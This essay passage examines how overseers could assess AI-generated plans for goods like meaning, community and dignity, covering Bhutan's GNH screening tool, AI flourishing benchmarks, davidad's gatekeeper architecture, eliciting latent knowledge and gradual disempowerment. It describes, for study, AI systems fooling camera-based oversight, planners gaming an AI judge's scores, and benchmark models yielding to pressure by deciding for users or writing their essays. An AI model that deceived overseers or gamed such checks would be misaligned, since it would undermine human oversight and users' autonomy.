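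Collective purpose rose only a little, if at all. But only 43 people answered the survey, so it could easily have missed an improvement as large as the one in social recognition. Some of the early group also had no job yet, and Kasy and Lehner calculate that the effect of having one may be about twice the difference between the groups. The result for purpose is therefore weakly encouraging at most.

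This experiment also doesn't separate the effect of work from the effect of money, as the one in Bangladesh does, because the early group averaged €1,280 a month in income and the waiting group €888. A comparison with long-term unemployed people in similar towns suggests that the benefits lasted. A year later, the index was 0.65 for participants and 0.52 for the comparison group, though only 30% of the comparison group answered the survey.

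Up to the end of 2022, the programme cost about €388 more per participant each month than ordinary support, and it raised participants' income by about €390. A reviewer who counted only money would have concluded that the two roughly cancelled out. Whether the programme is better than a cheaper cash payment depends largely on how much weight one gives to the scores in the table.

### Asking people whether life has meaning

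Researchers can roughly measure meaning by asking people about it in surveys. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked people whether they felt their life had an important purpose or meaning. Oishi and Diener (2014), in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, compared the answers across 132 countries. Life satisfaction was much higher in rich countries, but a sense of meaning was more common in poor ones, partly because people there were more religious.

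An assembly that used income or life satisfaction as a stand-in for meaning would therefore have ranked many of these countries in the wrong order. This doesn't imply that making a region richer would make life there less meaningful, because rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides income, and people may understand the same question differently in different languages.

Rising incomes could also make satisfaction a worse guide to meaning. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) argues that people with more money can get happiness from things they buy, while people with less have to rely more on feeling that their lives are valuable and make sense.

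People also find meaning in different things. When Americans said what gave their lives meaning, they mentioned careers more often than anything except family, according to *An Essay about Work Psychology and Psychology of Working* (2026). Suppose two residents both say their lives have meaning, but one finds it in nursing and the other in her grandchildren. A plan that replaces nurses would harm the first far more, but the assembly couldn't predict this unless it also asked where they found meaning.

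An even harder problem is that a survey records whether people feel their work has a point, and they can be wrong. Jahoda assumed that people could find some collective purpose in practically any job. If she was right, a planner could keep the survey score high by having people write reports that nobody reads, as long as they never found out. Most would probably be dismayed to find out, which suggests they wanted to be useful and not merely to feel useful. A reviewer would have to trace what happens to the work to check whether it is useful, and that may be impossible under an incomprehensible plan.

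### People who do well without a job

*The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) found that retirement increased older Americans' sense of purpose, mainly among disadvantaged people who had left jobs they disliked. The study used the ages at which people qualify for a state pension to separate the effect of retiring from people's reasons for doing so. The finding is a serious problem for using employment as a measure of meaning, because some jobs evidently leave people with less purpose than they would have without them. A plan that abolished those jobs might do a lot of good.

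The result seems to conflict with the finding that retired people lack Jahoda's latent functions almost as much as unemployed people do. Both could be true because someone can have fewer appointments and colleagues but more time for what matters to them. Retired people have also usually worked for decades, and others think they have earned their rest. A 25-year-old whom nobody has ever needed has neither advantage, though the stigma might fade if all their friends were out of work too. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that despair set in later in Marienthal than it would have in a town where most people still had work.

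Cash had better results in Finland's basic-income experiment than in the Bangladesh experiment. In 2017 and 2018 the Finnish government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, with no duty to look for work and no deduction if they found it. Recipients later rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 in the comparison group. However, fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey, and the response rate in the comparison group was even lower. The payment was also close to the basic unemployment benefit, so recipients may mostly have appreciated having fewer forms and obligations. They were already out of work when the payments began, so the experiment didn't test how people would feel if a plan took away jobs they liked.

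### When nobody needs the effort

A plan could also keep people employed but leave them less to contribute. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments with about 3,500 people on tasks such as writing emails and coming up with ideas. People did better with AI help, but when they then did a different task alone, they felt less motivated and more bored. A manager who looked only at the quality of the first task would have missed this. The tasks were short, though, and being bored during an experiment is very different from finding one's career pointless.

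In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a far more extreme case, in which technology can do practically everything better than people can. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, where nobody needs human labour, from deep redundancy, where much of leisure loses its practical point as well. Under shallow redundancy, people could still exercise to stay fit or study to learn things, whereas under deep redundancy a drug could keep them fit and a machine could put the knowledge into their brains.

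Bostrom is fairly hopeful about such a world because people could enjoy activities for their own sake and adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer's aim is to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that dropped it in would not help. But such goals might not satisfy people for a whole life if they knew they had chosen them only to have something to do. The men of Marienthal drifted through their days even though they had cards and chess at their club, but they were also hungry and worried about their children's shoes, so they are poor evidence about people who have everything they need.

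Bostrom also thinks that some purposes could survive because they depend on what other people want. If Ines wants to hear from her old friend Ruth, no machine can make that call for Ruth, however well it imitates her voice. Ruth has that reason to call only while they are still friends.

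## Checklists and benchmarks that try to include these goods

The assembly's summary page would leave out Ruth's reason to call Ines, but someone could object that the page just needs to be longer. Researchers already have scales for loneliness and survey questions about meaning. In Bhutan, government officials score proposed policies for their effects on family life, culture and compassion. Since 2025, researchers have scored AI models on how well they support human flourishing, meaning a life that is good in all its aspects.

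### How Bhutan scores a policy

Bhutan's Fourth King declared Gross National Happiness (GNH) more important than GDP as early as 1972, according to *Bhutan's Long Journey Into the World Trade Organization* (The Diplomat, 2024). The country later developed a GNH index and a policy screening tool. The index is based on a survey of how people are living now, and the screening tool is a form on which officials predict a proposed policy's effects.

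Penjore (2008), in *GNH Screening Tool*, describes the original form. It lists 23 "determinants" of happiness from nine domains: health, education, living standards, ecology, good governance, culture, community vitality, psychological well-being and time use. Each member of a committee scores the policy on every determinant. For family, the scores mean:

- 1: the policy will probably reduce people's opportunities to spend time with family and friends;
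- 2: the evaluator does not know;
- 3: the policy should have little or no effect;
- 4: the policy will probably increase those opportunities.

The committee adds up each member's 23 scores and takes the average of the totals. A policy needs at least 69, the total for a policy that is neutral on everything. Penjore works through a hypothetical example in which four evaluators score a decision to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). These are some of the results:

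| Determinant | Scores from the four evaluators | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution | 4, 4, 3, 4 | 3.75 |
| Culture | 2, 4, 1, 4 | 2.75 |
| Values | 2, 1, 4, 4 | 2.75 |
| Economic security | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Family | 1, 2, 1, 3 | 1.75 |
| Stress | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| All 23 determinants | | 61.75 |

The policy fails by 7.25 points. (Two of the printed scores, a 5 and a 6, are off the scale. Replacing them with 4s lowers the total to 61.)

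Evaluators chose "do not know", which counts as 2, for 29 of the 92 scores. If they had put 3 each time instead, the total would have been exactly 69 and the policy would have passed. It therefore fails because of what the evaluators don't know, not because they expect more harm than good. Penjore intends the tool to penalise ignorance, which is sensible when officials can find out more. Honest overseers of an incomprehensible plan might have to put 2 for everything, giving a total of 46. They would then either reject every such plan, however good, or fill in the form from the planner's own forecasts.

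Adding up the scores also lets gains hide losses. A score of 1 is two points below neutral, so two 4s elsewhere make up for it. A policy could harm seven of the 23 determinants, improve fourteen and still pass. In a similar but smaller case, the Gross National Happiness Commission, then Bhutan's planning body, reported in slides from 2011 that a renewable energy policy had passed with 83.40 points from the Commission and 86.46 from the ministry, although both had scored it below 3 on equity, corruption, stress and two other items.

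The form has a space for measures to reduce the damage wherever an evaluator gives a 1 or 2. In a later version with 22 variables and a threshold of 66, officials recommend such measures for any item that scores below 3, according to Business Bhutan's *The Policy Formulation Process*. This is weaker than requiring a minimum score on every item.

### Bhutan and the World Trade Organization

Penjore's example uses hypothetical scores from only four evaluators, so it is not evidence for a popular story about the tool, in which a group of Bhutanese officials mostly favoured joining the WTO, scored the policy, and then mostly voted against it.

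Even if the vote did change, Bhutan has since changed its position again. It applied to join the WTO in 1999 and held four rounds of formal talks between 2003 and 2008, when they stalled. The Diplomat reports that some prominent opponents had feared WTO rules would clash with the happiness index. In April 2023 a minister announced that the government had approved membership. By then growth was slow, and many young people were out of work and many Bhutanese were emigrating. The cabinet approved new talks in June 2025, and BBS's *Bhutan resumes WTO accession negotiations after more than 18 years* (2026) reports that a delegation has attended the first formal meeting since 2008. The government hopes to join by the end of 2028.

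If the story is true, the officials may have noticed costs they had overlooked, or they may have reacted to a form on which every "do not know" counts against the policy. To find out which, someone would have to give a second group of officials the same 23 headings to discuss without any scores.

The evaluators need no data to fill in the form, so I would not call what they do measurement. In Penjore's example they disagree about whether WTO membership would help or harm Bhutanese culture. After a draft mineral policy failed the screening, officials complained that the criteria were too subjective. In Batra's interview *Bhutan*, Karma Tshiteem, who was secretary of the Commission, came close to conceding that the screening isn't measurement. He granted that there could be some subjectivity and said the idea was "to enrich the debate".

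That is still worth a lot, because a Bhutanese official has to put a number next to "family" and can be asked to explain it, whereas Boston's inspectors had no reason to write anything about community. The mineral policy's failure suggests the screening is more than a formality. But Ugyel (2024), in *GNH Policy Screening Tool*, lists "window dressing" among the issues in how officials use the tool. *Interpreting the GNH Determinants From Health Policy Perspective* reports that screening is mandatory and that the Commission had approved 22 policies by June 2017, but that count does not show how many policies the screening improved.

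### Grading AI models on flourishing

The Flourishing AI Benchmark is a set of 1,229 questions for AI models. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, sort the questions into seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. A model gets three scores in each dimension:

1. The objective score is the share of exam-style questions it answers correctly.
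2. The subjective score is for advice on realistic situations. Another AI model, playing an expert in that dimension, answers yes-or-no questions about the advice, such as whether the user could act on it. A weighted sum of the answers gives a score from 0 to 100.
3. The tangential score is for advice on other topics that also affects the dimension. If a model suggests discussing retirement savings with family, for example, the relationships judge scores that reply too.

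The score for the dimension is the geometric mean of the three scores (the cube root of their product), so one very low score pulls the result down sharply. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models, all now old. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 72, short of the target of 90, which the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary. On average, the models did best on finances (81) and health (72), followed by relationships (67) and happiness (65). They did worst on character (58), meaning (56) and faith (35).

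This looks like the pattern on the assembly's summary page, with money and health at the top and meaning near the bottom. But the low average for character comes almost entirely from the exam questions, on which the models averaged 32, compared with 87 for their advice. GPT-4o mini got 6 on the exam, 85 for its advice and 82 for tangential replies, which gave it 34 for character. Guessing would usually score higher than 6 on four-option questions, so the format or the scoring may partly explain the result. GPT-4o mini also helped grade the other models' moral advice.

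A benchmark with a dimension called "meaning" may not measure it. The exam questions on meaning come from academic philosophy, and a model could answer all of them correctly and still have nothing useful to tell a nurse whose job has disappeared.

The list of dimensions also depends on who wrote it. Six of the seven come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, but not as a principal part of it. The technology company Gloo, which led the project, added faith as the seventh, drawing partly on research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

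### ImpactBench

A newer paper, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), tests whole conversations. It turns 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark, into 809 metrics. Each metric describes either something a model should do (positive), such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, or something it should avoid (negative), such as making value judgements on their behalf. The metrics cover psychological, physical and social effects, divided into 14 subareas.

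For each metric, an AI model writes three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user and presses the tested model to fail, for up to six turns. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. The researchers tested ten models in 48,540 conversations. The table gives the share of conversations in which models passed:

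| Subarea | Positive metrics | Negative metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| All 809 metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |

A user asked GPT-5.6 Terra to help weigh a stable job against an offer in another city. The model began with questions and a way to compare the two. When the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." In another conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 first asked a student under deadline pressure for their own ideas, but later wrote the complete essay.

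Models do worst on autonomy and on learning skills, which are also hard to fit on a summary page. This may be because models are under pressure to please users, who often want an answer or a finished essay. But some users may just want to defer, and the metrics for some subareas may be harder to pass than others. Every model failed every negative test on one set of planning metrics, so the researchers suspect a problem with the scoring. They also stress that the test conversations are deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

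The benchmark's website gives models letter grades. GPT-5.6 Luna gets a B- overall, but a D- for promoting agency and an F for promoting learning. An assembly that read only the overall grade would miss the low grades for agency and learning, two of the goods it most needs to ask about.

### Which goods have a heading of their own

Two well-known frameworks assess well-being across whole populations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks current well-being under eleven headings: income, work, housing, health, knowledge and skills, environment, subjective well-being, safety, work-life balance, social connections and civic engagement. The Global Flourishing Study, which surveys about 200,000 people in 22 countries, builds on VanderWeele's six domains. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) lists these as happiness, health, meaning, character, social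 relationships and financial security.

The table shows which of the six goods has its own dimension in each instrument:

| Good | Bhutan's index | OECD framework | Global Flourishing Study | Flourishing AI Benchmark | ImpactBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Dignity | No | No | No | No | No |
| Autonomy | No | No | No | No | Shared with purpose |
| Relationships | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
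| Craft | No | Partly, as skills | No | No | Partly, as learning and skills |
| Meaning | No | No | Yes | Yes | Shared with agency |

Relationships have a heading in four of the five instruments, the most of any good. This counts against the idea that overseers would forget about friends and family. Community has a heading much less often, perhaps because most of these instruments start from individuals. Bhutan has a domain for community vitality but no separate one for relationships, so designers may include one of these two goods in place of the other.

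None of these checklists or benchmarks has a heading for dignity. They cover craft only partly at best, because a heading for skills does not include the chance to use them.

An instrument can partly cover a good that has no heading of its own. Bhutan's screening form has items on rights, discrimination and participation in government, which cover parts of dignity and autonomy. ImpactBench has a subarea for bias and discrimination. But a good covered only by a few questions under another heading can easily drop out when someone condenses the results to one page. The assembly would see "governance: improved" and might never learn that people had lost their right to a human hearing.

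### Measuring people now and predicting their lives later

Bhutan's survey and its screening form cover many of the same goods, but only the survey collects people's own reports of how they are doing. The survey is expensive because respondents answer about 300 questions and the government pays them for a day's lost wages. It also can't measure how people will be doing 15 years into a plan that hasn't started.

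To predict the result, a forecaster has to work out how the plan would change daily life, how that would affect the good, and how people would then answer the questions. The last two steps are fairly simple for household income, because the good is money and people can usually say how much they earn. Both are hard for friendship. A forecaster might correctly predict that Ruth will see Ines less, but still not know whether the friendship will survive or whether Ruth will count her companion chatbot as a friend when she answers the survey. Even a forecaster who predicts her answer exactly could be wrong about the friendship.

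Past data may also give false confidence. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells the anthropologist James Scott's account of German forestry, in which foresters from the eighteenth century onwards planted trees in neat rows and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and other countries copied the method. The soil deteriorated and the forests began to die, but this became visible only after several generations. A forecaster with decades of good timber figures would probably have recommended continuing the method.

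Bhutan could at least test its officials' judgement by comparing their old screening scores with later surveys. If policies that scored 1 on family had no worse results for family life than those that scored 4, overseers would have little reason to trust such scores. The comparison would take years, and it would be rough because emigration and the pandemic also affected families.

Ruan and colleagues propose a measure called Return on Flourishing, which compares what a policy or AI system adds to people's flourishing with its costs and risks. They want safeguards so that gains in one dimension cannot make up for an unacceptable loss in another, which would fix the main problem with Bhutan's total. But calculating the return requires estimating how people would have fared without the policy or system. The researchers say that their weights have no empirical basis yet, that nobody has field-tested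 the framework, and that it is not ready to serve as an AI system's reward function. They recommend pilots first. A pilot would let the assembly survey real residents, though, as with the recommender system, it might end while everything was still improving.

### Letting an AI judge the plan

Overseers who cannot follow a plan might ask a second AI system to assess its effects on dignity or craft. The best argument for this is that much of the relevant information is in the plan itself. An AI judge could search all 40,000 measures for details such as whether a person hears appeals, who chooses the joiners' designs and which households have to move, without predicting anyone's survey answers.

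AI judges are also fairly consistent. When GPT-5.6 Luna judged the same 240 conversations three times, it reached the same verdict every time in 82.5% of them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to review a sample, and the judge agreed with the majority in 83.3% of the cases they compared, versus about half expected by chance. The experts often disagreed with one another. On four metrics that several of them rated, pairs of experts gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the metric, and they agreed least on whether a model had properly helped someone learn. An AI judge may therefore be about as reliable as a typical expert, and it is much cheaper.

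But the experts could check the judge because they could read six-turn conversations, and no panel could check its verdict on an incomprehensible plan that way. Overseers could instead test the judge on old plans. For instance, they could give it only the documents that officials had before clearing a neighbourhood and ask it to predict how residents would feel two years later. They would have to avoid the West End, since any large language model's training data probably includes accounts of it. Even a judge that did well might fail on plans that no human would have designed.

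Schmer-Galunder's objection is more basic. An involuntary twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, and only someone who knows the people and their customs can tell which it is. Anthropologists typically live with a community for one to three years to learn such things. A judge that has only records of what people do may misunderstand what those actions mean to them. But an AI system could interview every resident at length, which no anthropologist has time to do. The interviews would probably help it a great deal in understanding the region as it is, but less in understanding a way of life that does not exist yet.

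The judge would also become part of the proxy. If the assembly always approved the plan with the highest dignity score, planners would learn what raises the score, much as an assistant might learn to add "but you know best" to its orders. Overseers would want to know who built the judge. In ImpactBench, the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models being judged. Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same company, came first and second on both kinds of metric. They may have been the best, but the results would be more convincing with a judge from another company.

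Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI developers to make human flourishing a technical goal, alongside preventing harm. They warn that this could become paternalism if a system has hidden assumptions about the good life, and they think people and communities should decide for themselves what it aims for. An assembly that approved a plan because an AI judge gave it 8 out of 10 for autonomy would be handing part of that decision to the judge. It would do better to have the judge list the specific changes the plan would make, such as ending appeals to a person, and let the members decide how much each one matters. The members could also check some of these changes against the plan's text.

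## Proposals that leave most goods out of the review on purpose

Bhutan's screening form and the flourishing benchmarks give reviewers more goods to consider. Some AI safety researchers would instead have overseers check only a short list of conditions, such as that a plan kills nobody and leaves people free. People would then look after most of what makes their own lives good.

There are good reasons to leave most goods out of the review. An assembly that scores plans for meaning has to adopt somebody's account of meaning, and residents who reject that account still have to live with the result. A bad measure can also do more harm than none if planners find easy ways to raise the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. And overseers can misjudge what people value, as Boston's planners did in the West End. People disagree far less about whether it is bad to be killed or to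 starve than they do about meaning.

### A short list of forbidden outcomes

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, worked out a detailed version of this idea in his open agency architecture of 2022. In outline, it works like this:

1. People and AI systems build a world model, a formal description of how the world works, from scientific data. Where they are unsure, they keep a whole range of possible descriptions.
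2. Other AI systems help people express what they want, and what they forbid, in the formal language of the model. The result is a specification.
3. A planner searches for a course of action that does well in the model.
4. A checker tries to prove that this course of action meets the specification under every description in the range. AI systems may make the checker faster, but they cannot affect whether its answer is correct.

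People then read reports on the proposal and on what would happen without it, and vote on whether to go ahead.

The invented region's assembly would then need to understand only the world model and the specification, not all 40,000 linked measures. It could trust the checker with the rest, much as mathematicians would trust Lean to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a proof about the region is only as reliable as the model of it, and davidad admits that it is speculative to hope for a model that is accurate enough and that people fully understand.

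A full specification of human values would be impossibly long, so the design relies on what davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with what is required or forbidden). According to this hypothesis, people can find a set of features of the world's future that they can each understand and feasibly keep near zero, and keeping them all there would make existential safety very likely. Existential safety means that humanity avoids extinction and similarly permanent disasters.

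Many of these features would probably concern boundaries that an AI system must not cross, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings. *Safety First*, a post on the hypothesis, quotes davidad as saying that "we do not need to load much ethics or aesthetics" into such rules. Such rules would probably cover deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary. In a 2023 tweet quoted in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, he suggests that a powerful "night watchman" should perhaps only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. The 2022 proposal also mentions a minimum of good things, such as everyone being able to afford at least their previous standard of living.

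The list is short because the aim is only to get through a dangerous period of AI development without causing anything worse. *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* quotes davidad's view that aligning AI with "all that is good and beautiful" is not the main problem. He would also limit the top-level plan to some number of decades, which would give people time to work out a more ambitious kind of alignment.

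So even if the hypothesis is true, a plan that meets the conditions need not be good for a region. The assembly could approve a plan under which nobody dies early and everybody is richer, but the towns are empty. The theorem on omitted attributes implies that a strong planner would tend to push whatever the specification leaves out as low as possible. The 2022 design partly addresses this by letting people with different wishes bargain over the plan, so a village could ask to stay together. But someone would still have to state that wish in formal language, which means operationalizing community after all.

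### Safeguarded AI in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this line of research with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which davidad directed. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

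In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), davidad explains that he had come to expect general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that team to tools for formal modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

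Nora Ammann then took over as director, and davidad became a technical adviser. Ammann writes in the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to prove that software and hardware are secure.

These projects may well be useful, but they will not show whether a short list of conditions can keep a society safe. Engineers can state quite precisely what a firewall should do. The programme's work on drug supply chains, for which a team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, is a little closer to the assembly's problem. ARIA has also funded six teams to study how specifications can reflect society's values.

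### Leaving the verdict to people later

Overseers could also postpone judging most goods. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its owner cannot follow the more complicated plans, so the owner approves a plan if the diamond still seems to be there in predicted camera footage. The owner would therefore also approve a plan that swaps in a fake diamond or tampers with the camera to hide a theft. Christiano and colleagues want to train the system to report what it knows about the real diamond.

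They suggest that honest answers to quite narrow questions might be enough to guide even a very powerful AI system. Overseers would check that people stay safe and able to deliberate, but would not have to decide whether a distant future is good. The people themselves would judge that later, once they had had time to think about it.

Applied to the region, these proposals support the following argument:

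1. Overseers can check whether a plan would seriously harm people or take away their freedom, even if they cannot follow it.
2. Safe and free people know better than overseers which friendships, crafts and communities they want.
3. They will look after these goods themselves, and change course if they notice a loss.
4. Overseers can therefore leave these goods out of the review.

The review would keep autonomy and the parts of dignity that concern rights and coercion, and would drop community, relationships, craft and meaning. Some of the evidence fits this proposal well. People keep up chess and knitting for their own sake, and some older Americans gained a sense of purpose by retiring.

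### Checking whether people are free

Overseers can easily check some parts of freedom in the text of a plan, such as whether residents may refuse a job, leave the region or appeal to a human. An approval score would be a poor substitute for these checks, since people sometimes give higher ratings to assistants that take over their judgement. But rights on paper may mean little in practice. A joiner who is allowed to refuse the job that software assigns has little freedom if no other job is available, and overseers who cannot follow the plan may be unable to tell whether one will be.

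The ability to deliberate is harder to check, because checking it requires telling persuasion from manipulation. Christiano and colleagues chose to ask about a diamond partly to avoid questions that are "philosophically fraught", as this one is. Suppose a companion chatbot gradually convinces Ruth that Ines is tiresome. It never lies to her or crosses a physical boundary, and Ruth would say she made up her own mind.

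An AI system that reports on Ruth's freedom might not help, because people can train it only on cases they understand. It might learn to translate what it knows into human terms, or it might learn to predict what a person would conclude from the footage. Both methods give the same answers in the training cases. But in a case too subtle for people to judge, a system that had learned to predict their conclusions would report that Ruth is free if she looked free in the footage.

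Free people can also lose a shared good without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose, crudely, that each of ten households on a street values each of its nine neighbours at €1,000. The plan offers five households new flats, each worth €10,000 more to them than their old one. Each household that moves loses €9,000 worth of neighbours, for a net gain of €1,000. Each of the five that stay loses five neighbours, or €5,000. The ten households are €20,000 worse off in total, although nobody forced anyone to move. To prevent this, they would need some way of deciding together, such as a tenants' association, and checking that each person was free would not reveal whether they had one.

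### Going back after a loss

The time limit in davidad's proposal should help people change course, because they could choose again after some decades. He is fairly confident that designers can use such limits to stop AI systems from locking in their results. But he also expects that certain kinds of lock-in could do harm in the meantime, and a few decades is a long time for some goods. Some losses can be reversed quickly, as when OpenAI brought back an older model within days, but others are permanent, like Boston's loss of the West End. A craft might survive a gap of twenty years, because people who can teach it would still be alive, but it would not survive a gap of eighty years.

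People also have to notice the loss, and the plan will have influenced the people who judge it. If residents adapt as most families in Marienthal did, they could approve of the plan in year 15 because they have forgotten what they used to want. It is hard to name a better judge, though. Today's assembly has adapted to its own circumstances too, and people who have lived under a plan know things about it that no forecast contains.

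The assembly could make it easier to go back by starting in a few districts and leaving the others alone. That would preserve some of the old towns and provide a comparison, but the other districts would have to wait for better clinics and higher incomes.

### Institutions that depend on people

People can look after their communities and crafts only if they still have some influence over the institutions around them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this influence without a coup or a hostile AI. Governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need their work. States that relied on their citizens for taxes and soldiers had a reason to educate them and give them a say, whereas states that live on oil revenue can more easily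 ignore them. If AI systems do most of the work, that reason disappears, even if people keep all their legal rights.

Goods that the short list omits, such as craft and friendship, could decline gradually. A region trains joiners because it needs joinery. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in a skill once they think a machine will take it over, so a craft could run out of apprentices before any joiner loses a job. AI companions can offer endless patience and affection, which few friends can. Meanwhile, the economy might grow quickly and crime might fall. An assembly that checked only for harm and coercion could approve every stage of this decline.

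They argue that paying everyone an income would not solve the problem, because residents would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Ammann, a co-author of the paper, takes up the same concern in the 2026 thesis for Safeguarded AI. She asks whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the channels people now use to keep those institutions roughly in line with people's interests.

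*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that people without wages could still have a great deal of power. They would own the capital that AI systems work with, and they could tax AI systems' earnings. As the main buyers of culture, they could reject what was bad for them, and others would imitate people who were visibly flourishing. A gradual problem also leaves time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI. The notes estimate that a scenario in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

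These are good objections to the prediction that humanity as a whole will lose control. They are a weaker defense of a short review, which works only if ordinary residents keep enough influence to protect their towns. According to the notes, only a small fraction of people are likely to own capital, and economic power is likely to become very concentrated. If a few rich owners stayed in charge, that would not help the region's joiners much. Imitation also works best when some people visibly do better than others, and if everyone in a town has lost the same thing, there may be nobody to copy.

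People's own AI assistants might also warn them. A commenter in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* raises this hope but doubts it, because an assistant that follows someone's preferences will also respect a preference not to question a cherished belief. The critical notes include a similar point in their attempt at the best case for the paper, a scenario in which most people choose assistants that play down what humanity is losing because they would rather not hear about it.

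*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by one of the paper's authors, argues tentatively that even fully aligned personal assistants might fail to solve collective problems. Whether they would fail depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. On the street of ten households, good assistants could arrange for each of the five households that would otherwise be left behind to pay €2,000 to one of the five that would otherwise move, in return for staying. All ten would then be better off than if five moved. But the assistants could also advise their clients to hold out for €4,900, or to let the neighbours pay, and the deal might then collapse.

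Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues underestimate how much people will resist. He argues that their feedback loops all make the loss of influence worse, and that they include none that might slow it, such as protest or a political movement. American urban renewal partly supports him, since protests helped to change it. But the protests came after the West End was demolished, and Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to lose much of its force when a state no longer needs its citizens' cooperation and can predict unrest.

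Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for example by the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of the law. An assembly could add such figures to a short list without scoring anybody's community or sense of meaning. It would still need to know how far human influence can safely fall, which they leave as a research question. According to the critical notes, handing decisions to well-aligned AI could also be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If AI systems made 80% of the region's decisions, that could mean residents had sensibly handed over bus timetables and drug orders, or that they could no longer keep a school open.
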